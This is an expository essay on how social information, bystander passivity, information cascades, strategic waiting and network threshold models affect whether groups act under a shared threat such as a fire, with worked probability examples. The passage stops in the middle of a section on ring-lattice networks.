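# How Social Information Triggers or Stalls Collective Action Under a Shared Threat

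## Deciding with others in view: the smoke-filled room and the basic ideas

People who face a common danger, such as a fire, a hurricane or a failing bank, usually learn about it from several sources. They see or smell something themselves, they may hear an official warning, and they watch what the people around them do. Psychologists, economists, network scientists and biologists have studied how these sources combine, because similar groups can respond in opposite ways. A few people may leave and the rest follow within minutes, or everyone may wait for someone else to move while the danger grows. Adetooto, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Arousal or Social Influence*, link many fire deaths to the delay between recognising a danger and starting to move, which can last from 30 seconds to more than five minutes even where alarms work and people can reach the exits.

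### The experiment and its benchmark

Much of the laboratory work on this delay goes back to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke seeped in. Some sat alone. Others sat with two confederates, who worked for the experimenters but posed as participants, and who ignored the smoke and stayed in the room. The rest sat in groups of three students, none of whom knew to expect smoke.

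Among students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two passive confederates. In the eight groups of three real participants, someone reported the smoke in only three groups (38%), and in only one within the first four minutes. People working alone noticed the smoke after about five seconds, while the first person to notice it in the groups took more than twenty. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, restate the 38% as a share of participants, but it is a share of groups, which matters for any calculation that uses it.

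If each member of a group of three decides independently and reports with probability 0.75, the chance that all three stay silent is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.016, so at least one of them should report about 98% of the time. This is the *isolated benchmark*, the rate expected if the same number of people each decided alone. The real groups fell 60 percentage points short of it. The 75% comes from a small sample, but even a solitary rate of 50% would give a benchmark of 88%, still far above the real groups' rate.

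If three people acted independently, each would need to report the smoke about 15% of the time for 38% of groups to produce at least one report. That is close to the 10% rate among students who sat with two confederates instructed to ignore the smoke, so two real strangers seem to have held a person back about as much as the confederates did.

Philpot (2020) quotes a later remark by Latané that it is "meaningless" to compare individuals with groups directly, because more people bring a "purely mechanical potential" for more help. For the same reason, each person can be less likely to help when others are present, even if someone in the group usually does. The Australian Psychological Society's *Will someone help* summarises a study of video footage of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts.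 That figure has no rate for lone bystanders to compare it with, and a fight between other people is not a danger that everyone present shares.

The right benchmark also depends on what the group has to achieve. One report is enough to warn a whole building, but in other cases each person has to get out. If three people would each leave 75% of the time when alone, the isolated benchmark is then that 75% of them leave on average and all three leave in 42% of cases.

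### When to act, and what a still neighbour adds

Each student had *private information*, what a person knows from their own observation and others cannot see directly. Students who were together could all see the smoke, but they could not directly see how the others interpreted it. They also had *social information*, what a person learns from other people's words or actions. No student received a *broadcast*, a message from one source to the whole population, such as a fire alarm or a radio warning.

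A person's *threshold* is the level of belief, or the share of neighbours acting, at which that person acts. The simplest rule for setting a threshold on belief comes from weather forecasting and, according to *Predictability and economic value*, goes back to Ångström in 1922. Let *C* be the cost of taking precautions, *L* the loss that precautions would avoid, and *p* the probability of danger. Acting always costs *C*, while doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so acting is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give an example where *C* is one tenth of *L*, so a forecast user should take precautions whenever the probability exceeds 0.1.

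Suppose a student in the smoky room faces that ratio. Getting up means a loss of 10 units in time and embarrassment, and sitting through a real fire means a loss of 100. From the look of the smoke, the student thinks there is a 20% chance of a fire. The average loss is then 20 units for staying and 10 for leaving, so the student should leave.

Now the student glances up and sees another person sitting still. Suppose people who decide alone stay seated 25% of the time when there is a fire and 80% of the time when there is none. Seeing one person sitting still then multiplies the odds of a fire by 25/80. The odds fall from 1:4 to roughly 1:13, which is a probability of 7%, and staying now looks better than leaving. If a second person is also sitting still, the probability falls to about 2%.

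In this way another person's inaction becomes evidence of safety, which is a reasonable inference if the neighbours judged the smoke for themselves. It is much weaker evidence if they are also waiting to see what others do. Someone who is waiting is almost as likely to sit still in a fire as otherwise, say 85% of the time compared with 90%. Seeing two such people sit still should lower the student's estimate of the chance of fire only from 20% to 18%, which is still well above the threshold for leaving. A student who treats them as two independent judges will stay when leaving is the better choice, and in a group of three, all of them can make this mistake about each other at once. Related misreadings drive the *information cascade*, a run of identical choices in which people follow those before them regardless of their own private information. Such misreadings can spread false reassurance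 through much larger networks.

The cost-loss rule sets a standard for good decisions but describes actual decisions poorly, which is why Roulston and Smith call it prescriptive in *The boy who cried wolf*. In their reading of the fable, the villagers lost patience when around 67% of the boy's alarms were false, although properly weighing the costs might have justified tolerating a rate as high as 90%. Similarly, at the threshold of 0.1 in the example above, a person who acts on a 10% chance of danger will be wrong nine times in ten but do no worse, on average, than by staying put.

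### Two errors, and why "helps" needs a benchmark

A *false alarm* is acting when there is no danger, and a *miss* is failing to act when there is. Anything that makes people slower to act tends to reduce false alarms but increase misses, and anything that makes them quicker tends to do the reverse.

The isolated benchmark also includes false alarms. On the assumptions of the worked example, three people who decide alone will produce at least one report in 98% of fires, but also in 49% of harmless incidents, because each person has a 20% chance of reporting a harmless incident. Both figures would be lower in a group whose members calm each other down.

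Latané and Darley could measure only one of these errors, misses. If the smoke counts as a sign of danger, their groups missed it far more often than three isolated people would have. They ran no comparison with something plainly harmless, such as steam from a radiator, so we can't tell from their data how many false alarms the groups would have avoided compared with three isolated people. The claim that "social information helps" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the benchmark and the type of error.

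### Replications and reanalyses

Kinateder and Warren repeated the basic design with a fire alarm instead of smoke. Each of the 150 participants stood in a laboratory comparing pairs of images, a made-up task, when the alarm sounded. A third of them were alone, a third were with a confederate who glanced at the alarm and carried on, and a third were with a confederate who walked out. Half of each group were tested in the real room and half in a virtual copy, where any confederate was also virtual.

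Their counts and regression coefficients show that, of the 25 people in each real-room condition, 17 (68%) left when alone, 3 (12%) left with the passive confederate, and 23 (92%) left with the confederate who walked out. The passive result is very close to the 10% found in 1968, even though the signal this time was a broadcast that 91% of the people in the real room recognised as a fire alarm and only 20% took for part of the experiment. One passive person still influenced others despite an official signal. The result for the active confederate was new, and it shows that social information can encourage action as well as discourage it.

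The pattern was weaker in the virtual version, where 36% of participants left when they were alone, 24% when a passive bystander was present and 60% when an active one was. But 68% of the virtual participants thought the alarm was part of the experiment, so the results from the real room are better evidence.

Kinateder and Warren found no reliable difference in perceived risk between the bystander conditions, and perceived risk did not predict who left. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people read inaction as evidence of safety, which implies that those with a passive neighbour should have reported a lower sense of risk. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) allows that other people's passivity may lower a person's estimate of the danger, or may lead the person to set that estimate aside and go along with the group.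 A questionnaire after the event does not separate these explanations well, since people may revise their memory of how worried they were. Still, the evidence that passive company holds people back is much stronger than the evidence that it does so by changing what they believe.

Adetooto and colleagues ran a smaller version with 22 participants at Purdue University. Each was working beside a confederate when a loud alarm went off, and the confederate either left or stayed. The odds that a participant would leave were about 22 times higher when the confederate left, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 times to more than 300, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Skin conductance, heart rate and skin temperature did not predict who left, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 22. No participant faced the alarm alone, so the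 study cannot separate the effect of a neighbour leaving from the effect of one staying seated. Kinateder and Warren's experiment can, because it included a solitary condition. In their real room, 68% of people left when alone. A departing confederate raised that figure by 24 percentage points and a seated one lowered it by 56, although the high baseline left less room for an increase than for a decrease.

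The broadest check on the group effect concerns helping in general, mostly cases where someone else is in trouble. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, re-examined a 1981 review of more than 50 studies by Latané and Steve Nida and corrected a small error in one of its averages. The correction changed the conclusion for bystanders who know of each other but cannot see each other. In such groups, somebody helped 89% of the time, compared with 82% for a single bystander, a statistically significant difference. Where bystanders could see or talk to each other, groups as a whole helped less often than single bystanders, although the chance of help did not fall steadily as groups grew. In every setting, each individual became less likely to help as the number of bystanders rose.

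Stalder compares groups with one person. Adding the isolated benchmark for three people changes the picture again:

| Setting | One person alone | Groups of three | Isolated benchmark for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke room (Latané and Darley) | 75% | 38% | 98% |
| Real groups in view of each other (Stalder) | 61% | 49% | 94% |
| Bystanders out of each other's sight (Stalder) | 80% | 91% | 99% |

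The benchmarks in the lower two rows are rough, because they start from averages over different studies, and each figure for groups of three rests on only four comparisons. The groups in the bottom row were also hypothetical, since the reviewers calculated what a full group would have done from the behaviour of single participants who believed others were present. Even so, in the bottom row a victim is more likely to get help from three separated bystanders than from one, but less likely than from three people who each believe they are the only bystander.

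The gap is much smaller when people cannot see each other. This is consistent with the gap being caused mostly by seeing others do nothing, though Stalder cautions that the two sets of studies may also differ in other ways.

Other people's passivity also has less effect when the danger is clear. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which Peter Fischer and colleagues showed participants a man becoming aggressive towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of people who were alone went to help, against 6% of those who sat with a passive companion. When he was large and plainly dangerous, the figures were 44% and 40%. In the terms of the worked example, a neighbour's inaction has little influence on someone with strong private information.

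### Networks, and three meanings of clustering

Everyone in the smoke-filled room could see everyone else, but in a town or an office tower each person sees only some of the others. The pattern of who observes whom is a network. Two people with a tie between them are neighbours, whether or not they live near each other. Writers use "clustering" for three different properties of networks, which can occur separately.

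*Network clustering* is the degree to which a person's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. It depends only on the ties between people, whereas *clustered action* describes their behaviour. Action is clustered in the network when people with ties to each other act alike, as when some streets evacuate over several days and others stay put. Influence can produce that pattern, but so can seeing the same smoke. Action is clustered in time when many people act at the same moment, which a siren can cause even in a crowd of strangers with no ties.

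*Stagnation* is a long period in which few or no people act even though evidence that they should keeps arriving. The five silent groups in 1968 were a small example, since the smoke kept thickening while they sat there.

Two artificial networks help researchers isolate the effect of network clustering. In a *ring lattice*, people stand in a circle and have ties to the nearest few on each side. A person with two neighbours on each side has four neighbours, who form six possible pairs. Three of those pairs are tied to each other, so network clustering is 50%. In a *random regular network*, everyone again has four ties, but the ties are placed at random. With 100 people, network clustering is then only about 2%.

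Each person can watch the same number of people in both networks, but their neighbours' inaction may not be equally informative. In the ring, two of a person's neighbours who stay still have quite possibly been taking their cue from each other, and counting them as two separate judgments repeats the error made in the smoke-filled room. In the random network, the two probably cannot see each other, although each has other neighbours to wait for. News also travels faster in the random network. In a ring of 100 people with four ties each, a signal passed from neighbour to neighbour takes 25 steps to reach the far side, while in the random network it reaches most people in four or five.

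## Choosing one after another: the information cascade

In the smoke-filled room, three students watched one another at the same time. The reasoning is easier to follow when people decide one at a time and each sees what everyone before them chose. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models this kind of sequence to explain why whole populations settle on the same fashion, crop or medical treatment, sometimes wrongly, and then abruptly change. The people in the model are fully rational, gain nothing from conforming and cannot affect one another's outcomes, yet they still end up ignoring their own information.

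### The first three people

The same model can be applied to a threat. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a building is on fire. People decide one at a time, and only once, whether to leave or stay. Each person has one private signal of fire or safety, which is right 70% of the time, independently of the other signals. Each person sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Assume for now that staying during a fire is as bad as leaving when there is none. People then leave if they think the chance of fire is above 50%, stay if they think it is below 50%, and toss a coin if they think it is exactly 50%.

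The first person has only a private signal. The person leaves if the signal indicates fire, which raises the probability of fire from 50% to 70%, and stays if it indicates safety, which lowers the probability to 30%. Everyone who chooses later can therefore work out the first person's signal from that choice.

Suppose the first person left. If the second person also has a fire signal, the odds of a fire are 7/3 × 7/3, or 49:9 (a probability of 84%), and the second person leaves too. If the second person has a safe signal, the two signals cancel out, the probability is back at 50%, and the second person flips a coin.

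The third person has seen two people leave. The first must have had a fire signal, but the second may have had a safe one and left because of a coin toss. The probability that both leave is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595 if there is a fire and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195 if there isn't. Seeing both leave roughly triples the odds of a fire and raises its probability to 75%. If the third person's own signal is safe, that probability falls only to 57%, so the third person leaves whichever signal they receive.

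The fourth person knows that the third would have left in any case, and so learns nothing from that choice. This puts the fourth in the same position as the third, and the same is true of everyone after them. An information cascade has begun, and the probability of fire inferred from people's choices stays at 75% however many follow. If the first two people stay, a cascade of staying begins in the same way. If one leaves and the other stays, their signals cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first.

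### How often the queue is wrong

In a fire, the first two people start a correct cascade with probability 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.195. With probability 0.21 they choose differently, and the next two face the same chances. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has started is about 1 in 2,500. About a quarter of cascades are wrong (0.195/(0.595 + 0.195)).

People late in the queue are right slightly more often than the 70% they would manage alone, but far less often than the 92% that a simple majority of eleven private signals would achieve. The outcome also depends on the order of the signals. Everyone leaves if two fire signals come before two safe ones, but everyone stays if the same four signals arrive in the reverse order.

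Whether the queue does better than people deciding alone depends on what the group has to achieve. When people decide alone, about 70% leave in every fire. In the queue, nearly everyone leaves in three fires out of four and hardly anyone leaves in the rest. If a single departure is enough to raise the alarm, the queue does much worse. In 19.5% of fires the first two people stay and nobody leaves, while ten people deciding alone would all stay in about six fires in a million. The queue does better in harmless incidents, where someone leaves only about 40% of the time, compared with 97% for ten people deciding alone.

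The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in the same year and called the result herding. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) set out the differences in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey that the *Journal of Economic Literature* published in final form in 2024. Banerjee's people choose a point on a line instead of one of two actions, and only the exact right point earns a reward. Some of them have no signal. The others have one that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they cannot tell which. Because a near miss is worth nothing, people copy a predecessor's point exactly instead of choosing somewhere between it and their own, so early choosers can lead everybody to the same wrong point. The two-action model is closer to a decision to leave a building, while Banerjee's resembles a search for the only open exit.

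### When one error costs more than the other

Suppose a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. By the cost-loss rule, people should then leave once the probability of fire passes one third. The first person still follows the private signal, because a safe signal lowers the probability to 30%, which is below the threshold. But if the first person leaves, a second person with a safe signal faces a 50% probability of fire and leaves too. A cascade of leaving now starts as soon as the first person leaves, while a cascade of staying still needs two people to stay. Misses fall to 11% and false alarms rise to 38%.

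If a miss is more than 7/3 times as bad as a false alarm, the first person leaves even after a safe signal. Everyone else also leaves whatever their signal, so there are no misses and no choice carries any information.

These figures assume that half of all incidents are fires. Real fires are rarer, which favors staying. If one incident in ten is a fire and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the two adjustments cancel exactly and the results match the original example. If a miss is still nine times as bad but only about one incident in nineteen is a fire, the first person's decision to stay is enough to start a cascade of staying.

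| Situation | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each person alone (in all the cases below) | 30% | 30% |
| Queue, equal costs, half of incidents are fires | 25% | 25% |
| Queue, a miss costs twice as much, half are fires | 11% | 38% |
| Queue, a miss costs nine times as much, 1 in 19 is a fire | 38% | 11% |

The queue figures are for people far back in the line. A lone person follows the private signal in every row, so the changes come entirely from watching others. Which error the queue reduces depends on whether people lean towards leaving or staying before getting any signal. When danger is rare enough, watching others makes misses more common than deciding alone does.

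### What a broadcast can change

Suppose again that leaving needlessly and staying in a fire are equally bad, and that 500 people have left because the first two did. The radio then announces that the building is safe. Such announcements are right 65% of the time, less often than any one person's private signal. The announcement lowers the probability of fire from 75% to 62%. For a person with a safe signal, the probability is now 41%, so that person stays. People are acting on their own signals again, and the cascade has broken. Any broadcast that is right more than 57% of the time would break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that a public signal weaker than one person's private signal can end a cascade of any length, because the cascade rests on the evidence of only the first few people.

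The crowd may not reverse after this broadcast. If there is no fire, the people who have yet to choose settle on staying 62% of the time. If there is a fire and the broadcast is mistaken, they wrongly settle on staying 11% of the time. Repeated broadcasts help more. With private signals that are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time without any broadcasts, 86% with an average of one along the way, and 98% with an average of ten.

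A broadcast that comes before anyone has chosen can do harm. Suppose it is right 71% of the time, slightly more often than a private signal. Everyone follows it regardless of their own signal, so no choice reveals a signal and everyone is right 71% of the time. The first two people gain one percentage point from the broadcast, but from the third person on, people would have been right 74% or 75% of the time without it. A less accurate early broadcast works better. If it is right 65% of the time, people use it to break ties they would otherwise settle by tossing a coin, but it does not outweigh their own signals, and people late in the queue are right 79% of the time. An early broadcast that is right well over 80% of the time helps everybody.

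The 1992 proof that early information can hurt uses a much weaker broadcast, right only 51% of the time, and signals of three strengths. Without the broadcast, the first person acts on a middling signal, so if they don't act, the second person knows their signal was low. After an unfavourable broadcast, people with middling signals don't act either, so the second person can't tell whether the first person's signal was middling or low. This lowers the second person's expected gain by about a quarter.

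The mathematical argument that cascades are this fragile is stronger than the evidence from real ones. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a village in New Mexico where 60% of 84 growers had adopted a high-yielding hybrid corn by 1947 and only 3% still grew it two years later. But the villagers had eaten the corn and disliked it, which gave them much stronger evidence than a modest public signal would.

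The cascade model does not easily explain why most people in Kinateder and Warren's study ignored a fire alarm when one passive bystander was present. In the model, one person's choice reveals at most one private signal, so a reasonably reliable alarm should have outweighed it. Either people treat fire alarms as very weak evidence, or they stay for reasons other than information. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity for its own sake, or fear of sanctions, produces uniform behaviour that becomes more robust as more people join. Broadcasting a small amount of information would not break that uniformity.

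### When people can wait

The model fixes who chooses first, but in most emergencies anyone can wait to see what the others do. Chamley and Gale (1994) studied this problem with investors in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*. In their model, some players receive an opportunity to invest, which is a sign that conditions are good, and each of them can invest at once or wait. No player's profit depends on what the others do, so the only reason to wait is to learn from them.

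Lecture notes from Ohio State University, *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"*, set out the equilibrium. Let *V* be the expected gain from acting now, δ the share of a gain that survives one round of waiting, and *W*(λ) the expected gain from deciding next round, when each of the others with reason to act does so now with probability λ. *W* grows with λ because others' choices reveal more when they are likelier to act on what they know. Waiting would be worthwhile if everyone else were sure to act, but it would teach nothing if nobody else were going to. Unless acting is clearly better or clearly worse than waiting, people therefore act with the probability that makes the two equally good, so that *V* = δ*W*(λ).

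In a two-person version of the smoky building example, each person has a signal that is right 70% of the time. Leaving is worth 10 units more than staying if there is a fire and 15 units less if there isn't, and waiting a minute reduces any gain by a tenth. A person with a fire signal expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 by leaving now. Waiting to see what the other person does would be better, at 3.2, if the other were certain to leave on a fire signal, but worse, at 2.25, if the other were certain to wait. In equilibrium, each person with a fire signal leaves at once with probability 0.78.

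If neither leaves in the first minute, both conclude that leaving is no longer worth it and stay for good. This happens in 20% of real fires, compared with 9% if the two decided alone. In harmless incidents, the chance that at least one of them leaves falls from 51% to 41%. On average, neither person is better off than if they could not see each other, because the losses from delay cancel out the benefit of what they learn. If waiting a minute reduced the gain by 30% instead of 10%, both would leave at once on a fire signal. People are therefore most tempted to delay when a danger seems to be growing slowly.

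Chamley and Gale found that beyond a certain group size, adding players does not speed up investment and only increases the number who wait. As the number of players approaches infinity, a period of very little investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. Peck and Yang (2010), in *Investment Cycles, Strategic Delay, and Self-Reversing Cascades*, point out that when the group is large and waiting costs almost nothing, the only remaining inefficiency is too little investment, and possibly nobody invests even when conditions are good. In an emergency, the equivalent is failing to respond to a real threat, while false alarms almost disappear. *Rational Herds*, Chamley's 2003 book on these models, discusses recessions and describes an economy in which "everyone could be waiting because everyone is waiting."

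Waiting can also lead a group to act suddenly. In a model by Jianbo Zhang that the survey describes, some people have better signals than others, and those with better signals wait less. Nobody acts until the person with the best signal does, and then everyone else immediately copies that choice, so the whole group relies on one person's signal.

### Do people follow others when they should?

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested sequential choice in the laboratory using two urns. One held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*. The experimenters chose an urn at random without revealing which. Participants took turns privately drawing a ball and then announcing a guess about the urn, and they earned money for correct guesses. Each ball drawn indicated the correct urn with a probability of two thirds. In 56 rounds, the early guesses favored one urn strongly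 enough that later participants should have followed them whatever they drew. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds, or 73%.

Georg Weizsäcker tested the same behaviour more severely in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), a meta-analysis of 13 experiments based on the 1992 model. The experiments included enough decisions for him to estimate which choice paid best given how the other participants really behaved, mistakes included. When the best choice was to follow others and contradict their own signal, participants earned on average 53% of what they could have earned, barely more than by guessing at random. They gave their own signals much more weight than other people's choices.

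The urn results are nearly the opposite of those from the smoke-filled room, where most students held back when their companions did. In the urn experiments, people get a signal of known accuracy and have little reason to feel foolish about disagreeing. Smoke is ambiguous, and anyone who leaves does so in front of others. If people underuse others' choices when only information is at stake, then embarrassment, conformity, or not knowing how reliable their own impression is probably explains much of the passivity in the smoke experiments.

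Sigalou, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Determining social mechanisms for sequential decision-making*, studied sequential choices in a simulated evacuation. They analysed the choices of 382 people, who watched a video of a corridor with two unmarked exits. Eleven computer-generated pedestrians chose an exit one after another, and then the participant chose. The first nine choices were the same in every video and slightly favoured exit A. The last two varied, so that in one version most of the pedestrians had taken A but the most recent had taken B.

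About 60% of participants chose the exit that most pedestrians had taken. The rule "follow the majority" fitted the choices better than "follow the latest person" or a rule in which people become more likely to choose an exit as its lead grows. Of the 149 participants who said they had followed the majority, 78% had done so, compared with 49% of the other participants.

Counting heads is close to the best strategy under the cascade model. With two equally reliable signals, a person needs to know only how many more people chose one option than the other, not the order in which they chose. But the effect of the count was modest, and in two of the four versions the split between exits was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The leads were also small, at one or three pedestrians. More importantly, participants had no private signal about the exits, so the experiment shows which social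 information people use but not whether they would follow it over their own evidence. They also took part at home, with no smoke and no queue at the door, and the instructions gently encouraged following.

### Partial views and stubborn people

Real people see only some of the earlier choices and trust their own signals too much, which the model does not account for. But a group can still stop learning when its members see fewer choices. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen in which each person sees a random sample of earlier choices. If the sample is a single choice, then once that choice is a better guide than a private signal, everyone copies whichever choice they see, and later choices add no new information. Some people will still see and copy the minority choice, so the group need not act alike.

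Which choices people can see matters more. In a model by Antonio Guarino and colleagues, people see how many others have acted but not how many have declined, and they do not know their own place in the queue. A cascade of inaction cannot start, because someone who sees no action may be the first to choose. It becomes possible if people have some idea of how late they are, since a late arrival who sees few people acting infers that many declined. This suggests that people would fail to leave a real fire less often if they could see who had left but not who had stayed, though a cascade of leaving could still start when there was no fire. In the smoke-filled room, by contrast, everyone who stayed was in full view.

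A group can benefit when its members trust their own signals. In the worked example, if people at a tie follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin, they lose nothing, and the share of correct cascades rises from 75% to 84% because the second person's choice now always reveals a signal. If the first ten people ignored one another, each would be right 70% of the time, but the eleventh could count their choices and be right 92% of the time. The survey calls such people sacrificial lambs. The stubbornness in Weizsäcker's data therefore costs the participants money but gives later participants better information. It would stop being useful if everyone were too stubborn to learn from others.

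Cascades are fragile only if people realise how little evidence a long line of followers represents. The mistake from the smoke-filled room, taking people who watch one another for independent judges, makes cascades harder to reverse. In the example, someone who makes this mistake after seeing ten people leave will put the probability of fire at 99.98%, when the true figure is 75%. A modest broadcast will not shift that belief, so a crowd that counts every follower as a witness will hold on to a wrong choice much longer than the 1992 model implies.

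The model also gives every signal the same limited strength, whereas a real fire grows until somebody sees flames. Smith and Sørensen showed that if some people's signals can be arbitrarily strong, no wrong cascade lasts forever, because someone eventually has evidence that outweighs the crowd's choices. This can take a very long time, and their result sets no limit on it.

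## Thresholds on a network: when a few actors move everyone

People may hold back around others for reasons besides information, such as embarrassment or the greater safety of acting in company. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model that works for any of these motives, because it depends only on how many others a person has to see acting before joining in. His main example was a riot, but he also listed strikes, migration and walking out of a boring lecture. The model also applies to leaving a building.

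### One hundred people in a square

Imagine 100 people who can all see each other. One has a threshold of 0 and acts without any example to follow, another has a threshold of 1, another has 2, and so on up to 99. After the first person acts, the person with threshold 1 joins. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and the process continues until all 100 have acted.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still acts, but nobody else will follow a single example, so the process ends with one actor. The average threshold has risen by only 0.01, yet Granovetter points out that a newspaper would describe the original crowd as radicals and the changed one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

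To find the outcome for any crowd, let *F*(*r*) be the share of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. If a share *r* is acting now, a share *F*(*r*) will be acting at the next step. The number of actors grows as long as *F*(*r*) is larger than *r*, and it stops growing at the first point where

*r* = *F*(*r*).

In the first crowd, when *n* people are acting, *n* + 1 people have thresholds of *n* or lower, so exactly one more person is ready to join at each step until everyone is acting. A single gap in the sequence of thresholds therefore stops the process. This makes evenly spread thresholds a borderline case. With slightly more low thresholds, the process would continue despite a few gaps, and with slightly fewer, it would stop early.

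Chance alone can create such gaps. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds are evenly spread. In 37% of them, nobody has a threshold of 0. In another 14%, one person has a threshold of 0 but nobody has a threshold of 1. About half of the crowds therefore produce one actor or none. Everybody acts in only about 3% of all possible crowds.

The jump from a few actors to nearly everyone also appears with more ordinary distributions. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people act when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly 100 act when it is just over. The more varied crowd has more people with very low thresholds, who get the process past its early stages. A group's average threshold is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will act.

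Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes outcomes less sensitive to these small differences. In the crowd that stopped at one actor, if each of the 99 people still waiting has a 1% chance of acting early, there is a 63% chance that at least one does so at the next step. A second actor is enough to move both people with threshold 2, and everyone else follows. The same randomness can also start a wave of action when there is no danger.

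Granovetter's threshold model describes people who can already see one another. The smoke-filled room experiment showed that people are less willing to act first when those around them stay still. The model takes this reluctance as given, so it can explain whether a waiting crowd starts to move, but not how many of its members would have moved sooner if they had been alone.

### Limited views

The people in the square all see each other and give everyone equal weight. When Granovetter gave friends more weight than strangers in his simulations, action that had spread to all 100 people usually stopped before reaching everyone, and most often only one person acted.

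Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, modelled people who each see only a limited set of neighbours. A person starts acting once at least a share *q* of those neighbours are acting, and never stops. Watts calls any such spread a "cascade", whether or not people are ignoring private information. A *global cascade* starts from a tiny group and reaches a sizeable share of a very large network.

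Watts calls a person *vulnerable* if one acting neighbour is enough to make that person act. Someone with *k* neighbours is vulnerable if their threshold *q* is no more than 1/*k*. If *q* is 0.3, a person with three neighbours is vulnerable, because one neighbour is 33% of the total, but a person with four is not, because one is only 25%.

In a large random network, two people who know each other rarely have a neighbour in common. Almost everybody at the edge of a small group of actors therefore sees exactly one actor, and the group can grow only through vulnerable people. Let *p*ₖ be the share of people with *k* ties, *v*ₖ the share of those people who are vulnerable, and *z* the average number of ties. Someone who follows a random tie is more likely to arrive at a person with many ties, and reaches a person with *k* ties with probability *kp*ₖ/*z*. If that person is vulnerable and acts,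 *k* − 1 further people see an actor. A global cascade is possible when this leads, on average, to more than one further person for each one reached:

Σ *k*(*k* − 1)*v*ₖ*p*ₖ > *z*.

If everyone has four ties, the condition reduces to 3*v* > 1, so more than a third of the population must be willing to follow a single neighbour.

Very sparse networks fail this test because they break into small, separate pieces, so action cannot spread far even though nearly everyone is vulnerable. Very dense networks fail because one actor is a tiny share of anyone's neighbours. When all thresholds are 0.18, for example, people with more than five ties are not vulnerable, and global cascades are possible only if the average number of ties is between about one and six.

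Global cascades are hardest to predict near the upper limit. In a simulated network of 1,000 people with an average of 6.14 ties, Watts recorded a single global cascade in 1,000 random starts, and it reached practically everyone. Until then, the network would have looked completely stable. An observer who had watched hundreds of people leave a building without setting off a mass exit would have had no way to tell which departure would lead everyone else to leave.

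In this model, global cascades are more likely when thresholds vary more, and less likely when ties are spread more unevenly. People with low thresholds can have many neighbours and pass action on to all of them, but anyone who is vulnerable only because they have few neighbours can pass it on to hardly anyone.

Adding ties does not always dilute influence. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, show that in well-connected networks the effect of adding ties depends on how many people have low thresholds. In the simple case where everyone has *k* ties, Watts's condition becomes (*k* − 1)*F*(1/*k*) > 1. If half the population would follow one neighbour out of four, and a fifth would follow one out of 25, the left-hand side is 1.5 with four ties each and 4.8 with 25, so extra ties help. If thresholds are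 evenly spread, as in Granovetter's borderline case, the left-hand side is (*k* − 1)/*k*, which approaches 1 as ties are added but never reaches it.

### Groups that action cannot enter

Watts's assumption about common neighbours fails in real neighbourhoods and workplaces, where many people know each other's friends. Morris (2000) showed in *Contagion*, without relying on that assumption, that if people act when at least a share *q* of their neighbours do, action cannot spread into a group in which every member has more than a share 1 − *q* of their ties inside the group.

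To prove this, suppose nobody in the group is acting at the start, but someone in it acts later. One person must be the first to act, perhaps at the same moment as others. Just before then, none of this person's neighbours inside the group were acting. Those neighbours make up more than a fraction 1 − *q* of all the person's neighbours, so the fraction acting was below the threshold *q*, and the person would not have acted. Nobody in the group can therefore be first, and the group stays still.

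Conversely, whenever action stops spreading, the people who have not acted form a blocking group of this kind. For each of them, the share of neighbours who have acted is below *q*, so more than 1 − *q* of their neighbours are also in the group. The group may consist of everybody except the first few actors.

Suppose five colleagues all know each other and each has one contact outside the group, so 80% of each person's ties are inside it. If each will leave only when half of their contacts have left, all five will stay even after every outside contact has gone. Action then clusters in the network, with some whole groups leaving while others stay.

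Morris also proved that a small group can never set off an unlimited spread on any network when *q* is above one half. Suppose everyone has four ties, ten people are acting, and each other person joins only when at least three neighbours are acting. At most 40 ties connect actors to people who are not acting. Each new actor removes at least three of those ties and adds at most one, so the total falls by at least two each time and no more than 20 people can join.

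### The ring and the random network

The opposite effect appears when thresholds are one half or just below. In a ring lattice of 100 people, for example, each person has ties to the two nearest people on either side. If a person acts when two of these four neighbours do, and persons 1 and 2 start, then person 3 acts next because they have ties to both. Person 4 follows because they have ties to persons 2 and 3. The same happens on the other side, so two people join at every step and everyone is acting after 49 steps.

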